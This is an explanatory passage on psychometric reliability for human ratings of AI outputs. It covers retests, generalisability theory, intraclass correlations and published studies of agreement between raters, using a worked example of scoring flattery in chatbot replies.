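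The longer scale is more useful for checking what the single question measures. Once repeated ratings have provided both reliabilities, the team can use the formula in its original direction to estimate the true correlation. If the observed correlation were 0.28 instead of 0.35, the true correlation would be 0.28/√(0.30 × 0.41) = 0.80. About 36% of the variance in true scores on the flattery question would then be unrelated to what the scale measures, and averaging more raters' answers to that question would not reduce this share.

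## What does it show when the same person rates the same output twice?

A team with only one rater can still get the repeated ratings it needs by asking that person to score the same outputs again later. Psychologists call the correlation between the two sets of scores test-retest reliability.

If the errors are independent, the two sets of scores have only the rater's lasting opinions in common. A lasting opinion is the average score this person would give an output over many occasions. The covariance of the two sets therefore equals the variance of these opinions, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. If the errors are also equally large on both occasions, the standard deviations are the same, and their product is the variance of one set of ratings:

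retest correlation = variance of lasting opinions / variance of ratings

This is the formula for reliability, with the rater's lasting opinion as the true score. If the errors are larger on one occasion, perhaps because the rater is tired, the two occasions have different reliabilities, and the correlation is the geometric mean of those reliabilities.

Suppose one person rates all the outputs in the flattery example twice. The table compares this retest with the original design, in which a separate, randomly chosen rater rated each output once.

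| Source of differences | Variance | One rater scores everything twice | One rating by a random rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0.60 | Signal | Signal |
| Rater severity | 0.30 | No effect | Error |
| Stable personal reactions | 0.50 | Signal | Error |
| Momentary fluctuation | 0.60 | Error | Error |
| Reliability | | 1.10/1.70 = 0.65 | 0.60/2.00 = 0.30 |

Severity again makes no difference when one person scores everything. Most of the gap between 0.65 and 0.30 comes from the stable personal reactions. If this rater always finds a certain reply more flattering than other people do, both ratings of it will be high, and that counts as consistency in the retest. The 0.65 is the right figure if only this person's judgement matters, and the 0.30 is right if the team wants to know what people in general find flattering.

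Using more raters in the retest doesn't bring the two figures closer. If each output goes back to the randomly drawn rater who first scored it, differences in rater severity also count as signal, and the correlation is 1.40/2.00 = 0.70.

### Change, memory and shifting standards

The derivation assumes that the rater's opinions stay the same. If the rater's personal reactions change between the two ratings, so that old and new reactions correlate at 0.50, the covariance falls from 1.10 to 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. The retest correlation then falls from 0.65 to 0.50, even though the rater's errors are no larger on either day.

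Memory usually biases the result in the other direction. A rater who remembers giving a reply a 5 may repeat the 5, so the second rating contains the same error as the first. If this happens for 30% of the outputs, the correlation rises from 0.65 to about 0.75. Zhang and Colvin warn that such practice effects may be more severe for single questions than for longer scales.

The two biases can also cancel out. With both the changed reactions and 30% of answers repeated, the correlation would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65, the correct value. So a plausible retest correlation is not evidence that the assumptions hold.

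A shift in the rater's standard is harder to notice. If the rater becomes one point stricter about everything, the correlation stays at 0.65, so the team has to compare the average scores to detect the change. If the rater becomes stricter during each session and sees the outputs in the same order both times, the later outputs get lower scores in both sessions, which inflates the correlation. Shuffling the outputs for the second session prevents this.

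Rating can change a rater's standard. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) tests for this by having people label the same texts before and after their main task. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found evidence that taking part in one round of the American survey affects people's later answers to at least some questions.

A longer gap between ratings gives the rater more time to forget the first rating, but also more time to change their opinion. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 56 papers on language technology that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen gave too little information to determine the gap, and most of the others repeated the texts within the same session. Two papers compared different gaps. In one, consistency fell as the gap grew from a few minutes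 to a few days, and in the other it fell steadily between one week and one month. Both fading memories and changing opinions would produce this decline, so we can't tell from these results which gap gives the right estimate of reliability.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had people label possible hate speech again after two to eight weeks. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels did not decline further after the first two weeks, though the study had only 22 annotators. Two weeks therefore seems a reasonable default gap between repeated ratings of this kind.

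### Separating change from error

Two ratings give a single correlation, which depends on two unknowns: how reliable the ratings are and how stable the opinions are. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third rating can separate them. His model assumes that reliability is the same on all three occasions, and that the first opinion influences the third only through the second. The three correlations are then:

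first and second = reliability × stability from first to second

second and third = reliability × stability from second to third

first and third = reliability × both stabilities

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the last cancels the stabilities:

reliability = (first and second) × (second and third) / (first and third)

This works because error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, however long the gap, while change in the rater's opinions lowers the correlation between the first and third ratings more than the other two. If the flattery rater's opinions correlate at 0.80 from each occasion to the next, consecutive ratings correlate at 0.518 and the first and third at 0.414. The formula then gives 0.518²/0.414 = 0.65, which matches the rater's reliability.

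Survey researchers call this the quasi-simplex model and have applied it to hundreds of single questions. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, used three rounds of the General Social Survey, two years apart, and found a median reliability of 0.92 for factual questions and 0.66 for attitude questions. Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, analysed household surveys from seven countries and estimated reliabilities of about 0.94 for factual questions and 0.77 for self-assessments. Satisfaction with work averaged 0.74, close to the 0.70 that Wanous and Reichers considered realistic for questions about job attitudes.

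With only three rounds, there is no information left over to test the model's assumptions, and the model can estimate reliabilities above 1, which are impossible. Hout and Hastings got about 1.1 for five questions and 10.0 for another, on confidence in the federal government. A value of 10.0 requires a correlation of at most 0.1 between the first and last answers. The presidency changed parties between those two rounds, which may be why the correlation was so low.

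The assumptions are also doubtful for ratings of AI outputs. A rater's personal reactions may drift, but the part of the opinion that reflects how flattering most people find the reply probably doesn't. If the reactions correlate at 0.50 from each occasion to the next, as in the earlier example, consecutive ratings correlate at 0.50 and the first and third at 0.426. The formula then gives 0.25/0.426 = 0.59, which is closer to the true 0.65 than the 0.50 from two ratings, but still too low.

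Psychologists who run diary studies have a different problem. They ask people several times a day how they feel, and feelings can change within hours. Some therefore repeat a question within the same questionnaire, after a few other questions. Leertouwer and Schuurman (2025), in *Reliability for single item measures*, give the calculation:

error variance = average of (first answer − repeated answer)² / 2

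reliability = 1 − error variance / variance of all the answers

We divide by two because both ratings contain error. In the flattery example, the average squared difference between one person's two ratings would be 1.20, which gives an error variance of 0.60 and a reliability of 1 − 0.60/1.70 = 0.65. The standard error of measurement is √0.60 = 0.77 points, compared with 1.18 for a randomly chosen rater.

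Leertouwer and Schuurman point out that people may remember their first answer and want to appear consistent, and researchers usually can't check whether this happened. They also describe a model for long series of answers. It treats changes that carry over to the next measurement as real and everything else as error, so it tends to underestimate reliability, because some real changes are too brief to carry over. They conclude that no method is a gold standard for estimating the reliability of single questions, but still recommend documenting it. *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies* similarly advises researchers to build repeated questions into diary studies.

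Hiding a repeated question is easier when people rate AI outputs, because they can rate dozens of other replies in between. But some errors last longer than a session. A rater who mistakes a sarcastic compliment for a sincere one will probably do so again half an hour later, and repeating the question that soon then makes the rating look more reliable than it is.

### Stored and freshly generated outputs

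A retest is easier to interpret for AI outputs than for emotions, which can change between measurements. A stored output stays the same, so if a rater scores it differently the second time, the cause must be an error or a change in the rater's view or standard.

The same person can judge the same text differently on different occasions. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its function in the story. The expert did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. Cohen's kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had invented the labelling scheme. In two of the myths, the same function often began one step earlier or later than before. Some of the inconsistency was therefore systematic, which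 conflicts with the assumption of independent errors.

Results have also been mixed when people rated the same AI outputs twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), the average change was only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.66 across types of error.

If the team generates a new reply to the same prompt for the second rating, differences between the two replies can also lower the correlation between the ratings. Suppose that 0.20 of the 0.60 in output variance comes from differences between replies to the same prompt, and that 0.20 of the 0.50 in variance from personal reactions is specific to the wording of one reply. The two ratings then share a variance of only 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, and the correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.41 even though the rater has not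 changed.

Sociologists met a similar problem when they counted scientists' publications. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, took the yearly article counts of 240 chemists from a citation index and fitted the model for repeated measurements. The model fitted very well and gave a reliability of about 0.64. They found this implausible because it meant that miscounting by the index caused more than a third of the variance. They then added counts from a second index and proposed a different model. In this model, the counts had a reliability of about 0.94 as a measure of how many articles a chemist had published that year. The 0.64 was their reliability as a measure of the chemist's underlying propensity to publish.

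The same distinction exists between how flattering a single reply is and the chatbot's general tendency to flatter. A team interested in both could have the rater score some stored replies twice and also score new replies to the same prompts.

### How often do people disagree with themselves?

When two people rate a reply differently, they may have different views of it, or one of them may have been careless. The best argument for having the same people rate it again is that only repeated ratings can directly separate these explanations. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure annotators' agreement with themselves. They found only 56 relevant papers to review among more than 80,000.

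They propose interpreting agreement between annotators together with each annotator's consistency over time. Annotators who disagree with each other but give the same answers the second time probably have different, equally legitimate views. If they also contradict their own earlier answers, the text may be ambiguous or the annotators may be careless.

In one study, 16 people labeled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks ranged from spotting offensive language to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People repeated their own earlier answer 74.2% of the time and matched another person's answer 66.7% of the time. Both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary texts, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

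The experiment did not confirm the proposed interpretation. Two researchers classified texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these categories were not significantly related to either kind of agreement. The classification was itself unreliable, with kappas between the two researchers ranging from 0.02 to 0.47.

On average, the rate at which people disagree with each other equals the rate at which they disagree with themselves plus an amount that comes from lasting differences between them. Here people disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time, so inconsistency, rather than differences in perspective, accounts for about three-quarters of the disagreement. In the hate-speech study the rates were 35.8% and 25.5%, so inconsistency accounts for about 70%.

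Retests can also identify individual raters whose scores need checking. In the hate-speech study, Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators' self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would match about half of their earlier answers, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the 20.0% figure. That annotator may have adopted a very different standard in the second round.

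*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) objects that retests take time and money, but the team could retest only a random sample of its outputs. With 100 outputs rated twice, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.65 would run from about 0.52 to 0.75.

Self-agreement is weak evidence that other people would agree. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert marked up the grammar of medieval Latin texts and was over 99% consistent on word sequences that recurred weeks or months later. The expert cautions that a second annotator might have applied the scheme differently. The flattery team's 0.65 has the same limitation, because we can't tell from one person's ratings how much of the shared variance of 1.10 comes from the outputs and how much from that person's reactions to them. If a second person also rated all the outputs, the two people's scores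 would correlate at 0.60/1.70 = 0.35, where 0.60 is the variance that comes from the outputs. The difference between 0.65 and 0.35 is the share of the total variance that comes from stable personal reactions.

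## How does generalisability theory separate the sources of error?

Retesting one person shows how much their ratings fluctuate, and adding a second rater shows how much of a lasting opinion is personal. Generalisability theory combines retests and multiple raters in one analysis and estimates each source of error separately. Cronbach and colleagues (1963) began the theory by reinterpreting reliability as how well one can generalise from a single observation to a universe of observations, meaning all those the investigator would have accepted in its place.

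Generalisability theory treats a flattery rating as one sample from a universe of ratings: all those that any acceptable rater could have given, on any acceptable occasion, in answer to any acceptable wording of the question. Raters, occasions and wordings are facets, or sources of variation in the measuring procedure. An output's average rating over the whole universe is its universe score, the theory's term for the true score.

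As with the true score, the investigator decides what is acceptable. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) imagines one researcher who would accept any college instructor with a PhD in English as an essay grader, and another who wants high-school teachers.

### Seven variance components

Leaving the wording aside for now, suppose several raters score every output on several occasions. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) worked out the theory for two facets, which here are raters and occasions. Each rating is the overall average plus seven effects, one each for the output, the rater and the occasion, one for each pair of these, and a residual. The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance. The table shows these variance components for the flattery example.

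| Component | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Some outputs are more flattering than others, averaged over raters and occasions | 0.60 |
| Raters | Some raters give higher numbers to everything | 0.30 |
| Occasions | On some days, everyone gives higher numbers to everything | 0 |
| Outputs × raters | A rater consistently finds one particular output more, or less, flattering than other raters do | 0.50 |
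| Outputs × occasions | On some days, everyone finds one particular output more flattering | 0 |
| Raters × occasions | On some days, one rater gives higher numbers to everything | 0 |
| Residual | One rater scores one output unusually on one occasion, for example through a slip of the finger | 0.60 |

The residual is the momentary fluctuation in the earlier tables. The three zeros are assumptions that keep the example simple, and they may not hold in practice. For example, a news story about fawning chatbots could make all raters stricter for a week, and a rater's bad mood could last a whole session.

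### Estimating the components

Researchers estimate the components in a generalisability study, or G study. Suppose five people rate the same 100 outputs on two occasions, which gives 1,000 ratings. The classical method is analysis of variance, which calculates a "mean square" for each component. For outputs, the mean square is ten times the variance of the 100 output averages, because each average contains ten ratings. If the ratings were pure noise, all seven mean squares would be about equal.

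With the components in the table, the expected mean squares are 7.60 for outputs, 61.60 for raters, 1.60 for outputs × raters and 0.60 for everything else. The residual variance is therefore 0.60. The other components follow by subtracting the mean square that contains only the unwanted variance, and dividing by the number of ratings behind each average:

outputs × raters = (1.60 − 0.60)/2 = 0.50

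outputs = (7.60 − 1.60)/10 = 0.60

raters = (61.60 − 1.60)/200 = 0.30

The full formulas also remove the effects of occasions, which cancel out here.

Estimates from a real study would differ from these values, some by a lot. Five people are too few to show how much raters in general differ in severity, even if each of them rates thousands of outputs. If severity is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.30 would run from about 0.1 to 2.5. Brennan therefore recommends a large sample from every facet. The classical estimates for unbalanced data also come without any measure of uncertainty, which became known as the theory's Achilles heel, according to *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025).

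### Predicting the reliability of a planned design

A decision study, or D study, uses the estimated components to predict how reliable a different design would be, usually without new ratings. Averaging over k raters divides every component that involves raters by k, while the output variance stays the same.

The prediction depends on how the team will use the scores. Severity is again harmless for ranking if the same people rate all the outputs, so only outputs × raters and the residual count as error. Brennan calls their sum the relative error variance. If the team interprets the score itself, for instance by reporting that a reply scored 5.2 for flattery, it needs the absolute error variance, which also includes severity. Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

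generalisability coefficient = output variance / (output variance + relative error variance)

dependability coefficient = output variance / (output variance + absolute error variance)

With k raters who each score every output once, the relative error variance is 1.10/k and the absolute error variance is 1.40/k. For one rater, the generalisability coefficient is 0.60/1.70 = 0.35 and the dependability coefficient is 0.60/2.00 = 0.30.

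| Raters | Generalisability (ranking) | Dependability (absolute scores) | Absolute standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

To reach 0.80, the team needs eight raters for ranking and ten for absolute scores.

A D study can also compare extra raters with extra occasions. A second rating by the same person halves only the residual variance, so the generalisability coefficient rises from 0.35 to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.50 + 0.30) = 0.43. A second rater also halves the variance from personal reactions, which raises the coefficient to 0.52. With only one rater, the coefficient could not exceed 0.60/1.10 = 0.55, however many times that person rated everything.

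Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, describes a version of the dependability coefficient for deciding whether scores fall above or below a cutoff. It adds the squared distance between the average score and the cutoff to the output variance. If the average flattery rating is 4 and the team flags replies above 5, the coefficient for one rater is (0.60 + 1)/(0.60 + 1 + 1.40) = 0.53 instead of 0.30, because most replies lie well below the cutoff and are easy to classify. The ratings are no better at classifying replies near the cutoff, such as one with a true score of 4.9.

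### Intraclass correlations and the Spearman–Brown formula

Many researchers report the same quantities as intraclass correlations (ICCs) without mentioning generalisability theory. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) introduced the usual numbering, as in ICC(2,1), where the first number stands for the design and the second for how many ratings go into each score.

| Coefficient | Who rates, and for what use | One rating | Mean of nine |
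|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k) | Each output has its own raters | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) | The same raters score everything, and severity counts as error | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) | The same raters score everything, and severity doesn't count | 0.35 | 0.83 |

ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) are therefore dependability coefficients, and ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) are generalisability coefficients. The first row matches the second here only if researchers use each formula with the right design. When the same two people rate all the outputs, the ICC(1,1) formula gives about 0.24 instead of 0.30, because it wrongly assumes that differences in rater severity also increase the spread of the output averages.

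The choice can matter far more than it does in the flattery example. Shrout and Fleiss applied all the formulas to a small set of ratings by four judges of six targets. For a single rating, ICC(1,1) was 0.17, ICC(2,1) was 0.29 and ICC(3,1) was 0.71. For the mean of the four judges, the values were 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91. The values varied this much because the judges differed greatly in severity but ranked the targets similarly. Readers therefore need to know which type of ICC a researcher used to interpret a value such as 0.91.

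Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2024), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, warn that this freedom lets researchers pick whichever coefficient makes their procedure look best. They also object that the numbering encourages researchers to confuse whether severity matters with whether the results should apply to other raters. Shrout and Fleiss tied ICC(3,1), which ignores severity, to "fixed" raters, meaning that only the raters in the study are of interest. But a team can care only about ranking and still want the ranking to hold for new raters. The newer labels ICC(A,1), for agreement, and ICC(C,1), for consistency, avoid this confusion.

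Consistency coefficients for raters seem appropriate for some purposes, although some statisticians have rejected them altogether. Shrout and Fleiss gave a counterexample to one of those statisticians, John Bartko. If the same judges score everything and a researcher correlates their average scores with another variable, differences in the judges' severity can't affect the correlation. Counting those differences as error would make the scores look less reliable than they are for that purpose.

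The Spearman–Brown formula, which the section on alpha used for two questions, converts the reliability of one rating into that of an average:

reliability of the mean of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rating. With r = 0.353 and k = 9, this gives the 0.83 from the D study. Researchers can also solve it for k to find how many raters they need. Shrout and Fleiss recommend using the lower end of the confidence interval for r, since a pilot may have overestimated it. If that lower end were 0.25, the flattery team would plan for 12 raters instead of eight.

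The formula can also be used to calculate the reliability of a single observer's ratings when a study reports only the reliability of an average. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which the mean of 30 observers' ratings of interpersonal warmth had a reliability of 0.90. The investigator drew conclusions about how single observers perceive warmth, but a single observer's ratings had a reliability below 0.30.

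Spearman–Brown divides all the error by k, so it overestimates reliability when repetition reduces only some of the error. For one person who rates everything twice, it predicts a coefficient of 0.52, but the D study gives 0.43 because the personal reactions stay the same. Brennan gives a real example from a Californian science assessment, in which students did five practical tasks and raters scored the results. With one rater, the generalisability coefficient was 0.70, and Spearman–Brown predicts 0.82 for twice as many scores. Doubling the number of tasks does give 0.82, but doubling the number of raters gives only 0.72, because the raters already ranked the students almost identically, while students who did well on one task often did badly on another. Ten tasks with one rater would give more dependable scores than five tasks with three raters (0.80 against 0.70), with a third fewer ratings.

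### Crossed, nested and incomplete designs

A design is crossed if every rater scores every output, and nested if each output has its own raters. The design of the G study determines which variance components the team can separate. When two sources of variance always change together, the analysis gives only their sum.

| Design | What the team can estimate |
|---|---|
| One rating per output, each by a different rater | Total variance (2.00) |
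| One person scores everything twice | Outputs + personal reactions (1.10); residual (0.60) |
| Each output has its own two raters | Outputs (0.60); severity + personal reactions + residual (1.40) |
| The same raters score everything once | Outputs (0.60); severity (0.30); personal reactions + residual (1.10) |
| The same raters score everything twice | Outputs (0.60); severity (0.30); personal reactions (0.50); residual (0.60) |

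The fourth design is common, and it is enough for both coefficients as long as each rater will score each output only once. But the team can't tell whether the 1.10 reflects lasting differences of opinion or carelessness, so it can't predict how much a second round with the same raters would help. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about benchmarks, where a model's real strength on a question looks the same as a lucky guess if it answers each question only once.

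Nested designs suit crowdsourcing, where nobody rates more than a few outputs, but they make rankings less reliable. If one output happens to get two generous raters and another gets two strict ones, the difference in severity changes the ranking, so it counts as error even when the team only wants to rank. The coefficient for the mean of two ratings is then 0.60/(0.60 + 0.70) = 0.46, compared with 0.52 in a crossed design.

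Incomplete designs lie in between, with raters who overlap from one output to the next. Ten Hove and colleagues give the example of a project with 600 videos of children playing. Six assistants each rate 20 videos in a pilot, so 60 videos get two ratings each. Because the pairs of raters vary, the researchers can separate severity from the other errors without asking anyone to watch all 60. They can then predict the reliability of any design for the main study, including a crossed one.

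The overlap determines how much severity affects the ranking. If the flattery team assigned two of six raters to each output at random, a third of the severity variance would count as relative error, and the coefficient would be 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10 + 0.55) = 0.48. Standard analysis of variance can't handle the missing ratings in such data. In simulations by ten Hove and colleagues, maximum likelihood estimation worked best, ahead of a Bayesian method.

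### The wording of the question

The team has so far treated the wording as fixed, since every rater answers the same question. When a facet is fixed, its interaction with the outputs becomes part of the universe score. If the word "flattering" leads raters to notice compliments but overlook empty agreement, replies full of compliments will score higher with every rater on every occasion. The analysis counts this as true variance between outputs, although asking "How eager is this reply to please?" might have produced a different ranking.

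Suppose 0.12 of the 0.60 in output variance is specific to the wording. With nine raters, the generalisability coefficient for flattery across all acceptable wordings would be 0.48/(0.60 + 0.12) = 0.66, and unlimited raters could raise it only to 0.48/0.60 = 0.80. The team's own analysis would give 0.83 whether or not the wording made a difference, because a study with one wording can't distinguish the two cases. Brennan makes the same point about essay prompts, saying that an investigator who fixes them cannot logically draw conclusions about what would happen with others.

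The three numbers are related, since 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.66. Reliability concerns generalising from nine ratings to the average of all raters on this wording, and validity concerns generalising from this wording to flattery in general. Brennan attributes this way of splitting the inference to the psychometrician Michael Kane. This distinction explains why standardising a procedure can raise reliability while lowering validity. Brennan also points out that fixing every facet, the absurd limit of this approach, would by definition leave a study with no error.

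To estimate the wording's share, the team needs a second wording, which it could randomly assign to half the raters so that no rater has to answer two questions. In the example, the covariance between two people's ratings would be 0.60 if they answered the same question and 0.48 if they answered different questions.

### A published D study

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* shows how these choices affect real ratings. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails, all in Chinese. Two trained human raters and seven language models scored every text from 0 to 6. The researchers then predicted how reliable each student's average score would be with one to four prompts per type of task and one to four raters.

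With two prompts of each type and two raters, the generalisability coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for language models. A single human rater would need four prompts of each type to reach 0.80, while a third human rater would raise the coefficient very little. For email replies, adding a second language model to one human and one model lowered reliability, because the plain average then gave two-thirds of the weight to the models, whose scores were less consistent.

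These coefficients measure how well the scores rank students, so differences among one student's texts count as error. The study also reports coefficients for one rater and one prompt, with the prompt either random or fixed.

| One rater, one prompt | Human, stories | Human, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising to other prompts | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Same prompt only | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

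Scores for emails look less reliable than scores for stories in the first row and more reliable in the second, although both rows use the same scores. Students' performance varied more between email prompts than between story prompts. An evaluator who compares chatbots on a sample of prompts needs the kind of estimate in the first row. The flattery team compares individual replies, so it needs something closer to the second.

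The researchers focus on ranking, but their published components imply that a single human score for a text on a given prompt would have a dependability of about 0.63 for stories and 0.77 for emails, because one human rater was stricter than the other. Both values are rough because two raters are far too few to estimate how much raters differ in severity. The study also used trained graders, who scored student essays with an official guide, so its coefficients are probably higher than a team should expect from ordinary people judging flattery.

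### Are lasting differences between raters error?

The theory can separate the 0.50 for personal reactions from the 0.60 for the residual, but whether the 0.50 counts as error depends on the universe the team has chosen. If any acceptable rater could have done the rating, lasting differences between raters are error. If the nine people in the study are the only ones who matter, their personal reactions are part of what the team wants to measure, and the generalisability coefficient rises from 0.83 to 0.91.

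It makes sense to treat these differences as error because evaluators usually want to make claims about outputs. A team that reports that a reply is flattering implies that other people would find it flattering too, and a score that holds only for the nine people who rated it is of little use to readers. Ten Hove and colleagues argue in their guidelines that researchers who study agreement between raters should rarely, if ever, treat the raters as fixed. The coefficient of 0.91 is based on the same ratings and is higher because the question is easier.

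Machine-learning researchers commonly collect several people's labels for a text and keep only the majority's. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes a single correct answer, which may not exist for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. She cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Discarding the texts on which people differ wastes data and can make the trained models worse. Plank therefore urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels instead of only the aggregate.

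Plank distinguishes variation, where annotators give their best judgement, from errors such as lapses of attention, and regards telling them apart as an unsolved problem. Repeated ratings help, as they did in the section on retests, by showing which differences persist. In the flattery example, the variance between ratings of the same output is 1.40, of which 0.80 is lasting and 0.60 is not. However, persistence is an imperfect guide to whether a difference is an error. Someone who always misses sarcasm makes a lasting error, and someone torn between a 4 and a 5 may give a different answer each time without making a mistake.

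Severity is a doubtful case as well. One rater may give higher numbers than another because they find chatbots' compliments more excessive, or because they use the upper end of the scale more freely. Stanford AIMS Lab treats the second possibility as a bias in how raters use the scale, and describes a model that estimates where each rater draws the line between a 3 and a 4. But we can't tell from such a model whether two raters who draw the line in different places also feel differently about the reply.

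The two positions call for different designs. If the team wants to know how people in general see a reply, it should add raters. If it wants to know how each person sees each reply, perhaps to adapt a chatbot to individual users, then severity and personal reactions count as signal. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.70, as in the retest with randomly drawn raters. More raters wouldn't improve that figure, but asking the same people again would raise it to 1.40/1.70 = 0.82.

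A team may also want to know which replies divide people. Two replies can both average 4, one because every rater chose 4 and the other because half chose 2 and half chose 6. Both coefficients describe the reliability of averages, so a value of 0.83 does not show how well nine ratings identify the divisive reply. To find out, the team would have to score each reply by the spread of its ratings and check whether a second group of raters finds the same replies divisive.

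## How reliable have human ratings of AI outputs proved to be?

The reliability of 0.30 for one flattery rating is a made-up example, but several studies have found similar figures. Others have found reliabilities below 0.10 or above 0.95.

### Agreement between raters

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports the study most like the example. It used 100 prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and 21 language models, with two replies to each prompt. Ninety-four people in the United States gave replies an overall rating from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect), using a slider that hid the number. About half read the replies, and the rest heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Each person rated replies to only 20 of the prompts, so each reply got about nine ratings as text and nine as audio.

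A single rating of a text reply had a reliability of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30), measured as ICC(2,1), which counts differences in rater severity as error. The average of about nine ratings had a reliability of 0.74. The corresponding figures for audio were 0.31 and 0.81, but the difference between text and audio may be due to chance. A reliability of 0.80 for text would require averaging 13 raters' scores, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, or 20 if the reliability of a single rating is at the lower end of the interval.

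Even averages this reliable may not identify the better of two replies. When Broukhim and colleagues compared the average ratings of the two replies to each prompt, readers and listeners favoured the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than expected by chance. They attribute this to the difference between reading and listening, and they found that listening changed preferences more for some prompts than for others. But another reason is probably that the ICCs measure how well the ratings separate 200 replies to many different prompts, whereas picking a winner depends on the difference between two replies to the same prompt, which can be small. Knowing how often two separate groups of readers pick the same winner would help show how much the format contributes.

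Studies that ask people to compare AI outputs have usually reported only how often two people prefer the same one. Broukhim and colleagues list earlier agreement rates of 73 to 77% for summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless replies, and 60% for music. If raters choose each side equally often, they would agree half the time by chance, so these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.46 to 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20.

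Professional training doesn't guarantee better agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about mental-health problems. They rated every reply on eight qualities, each on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) for the eight qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest on replies about suicide and self-harm and highest on replies about ADHD.

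For one quality, Krippendorff's alpha (which measures agreement between raters, not internal consistency) was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues describe this as structured disagreement worse than chance. Differences in the psychiatrists' severity are a more likely explanation than opposite rankings of the replies, because all eight ICCs were positive and the psychiatrists differed in severity by up to 1.69 points. Krippendorff's alpha compares how much ratings of the same reply differ with how much any two ratings in the dataset differ. Two ratings of the same reply always come from different people, while two ratings picked at random sometimes come from the same person, so large differences in severity can make alpha negative even if everyone ranks the replies similarly.

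In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve such disagreement. A larger panel wouldn't make the psychiatrists agree more, but it would make their average rating more reliable. For the quality with an ICC of 0.30, the average of nine psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.79. The main problem with this average is that it might represent a compromise that no psychiatrist would endorse.

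It's also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the psychiatrists' differing philosophies. Some psychiatrists were consistently more severe than others, which carelessness can't explain. But each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the rest of the disagreement could be a mixture of lasting differences in their views and momentary fluctuation.

Agreement also varies a lot between qualities. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five researchers in AI for chemistry judged a drug-discovery assistant's answers to 30 questions, using three labels for each of four qualities. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity of structure and staying within scope. The raters could see notes on what each answer should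 contain, which gave them something close to an answer key for completeness. They had nothing similar for staying within scope, and the number of answers each rater marked as falling short of the assistant's scope ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30.

The overall kappa in this study was 0.54, but the four separate kappas average about 0.3. Granqvist and colleagues explain that the overall figure pools all four qualities, so differences between the qualities count as agreement. For example, if every rater gives mostly high marks for relevance and lower marks for completeness, their pooled marks will correlate even if they disagree about which answers are most relevant.

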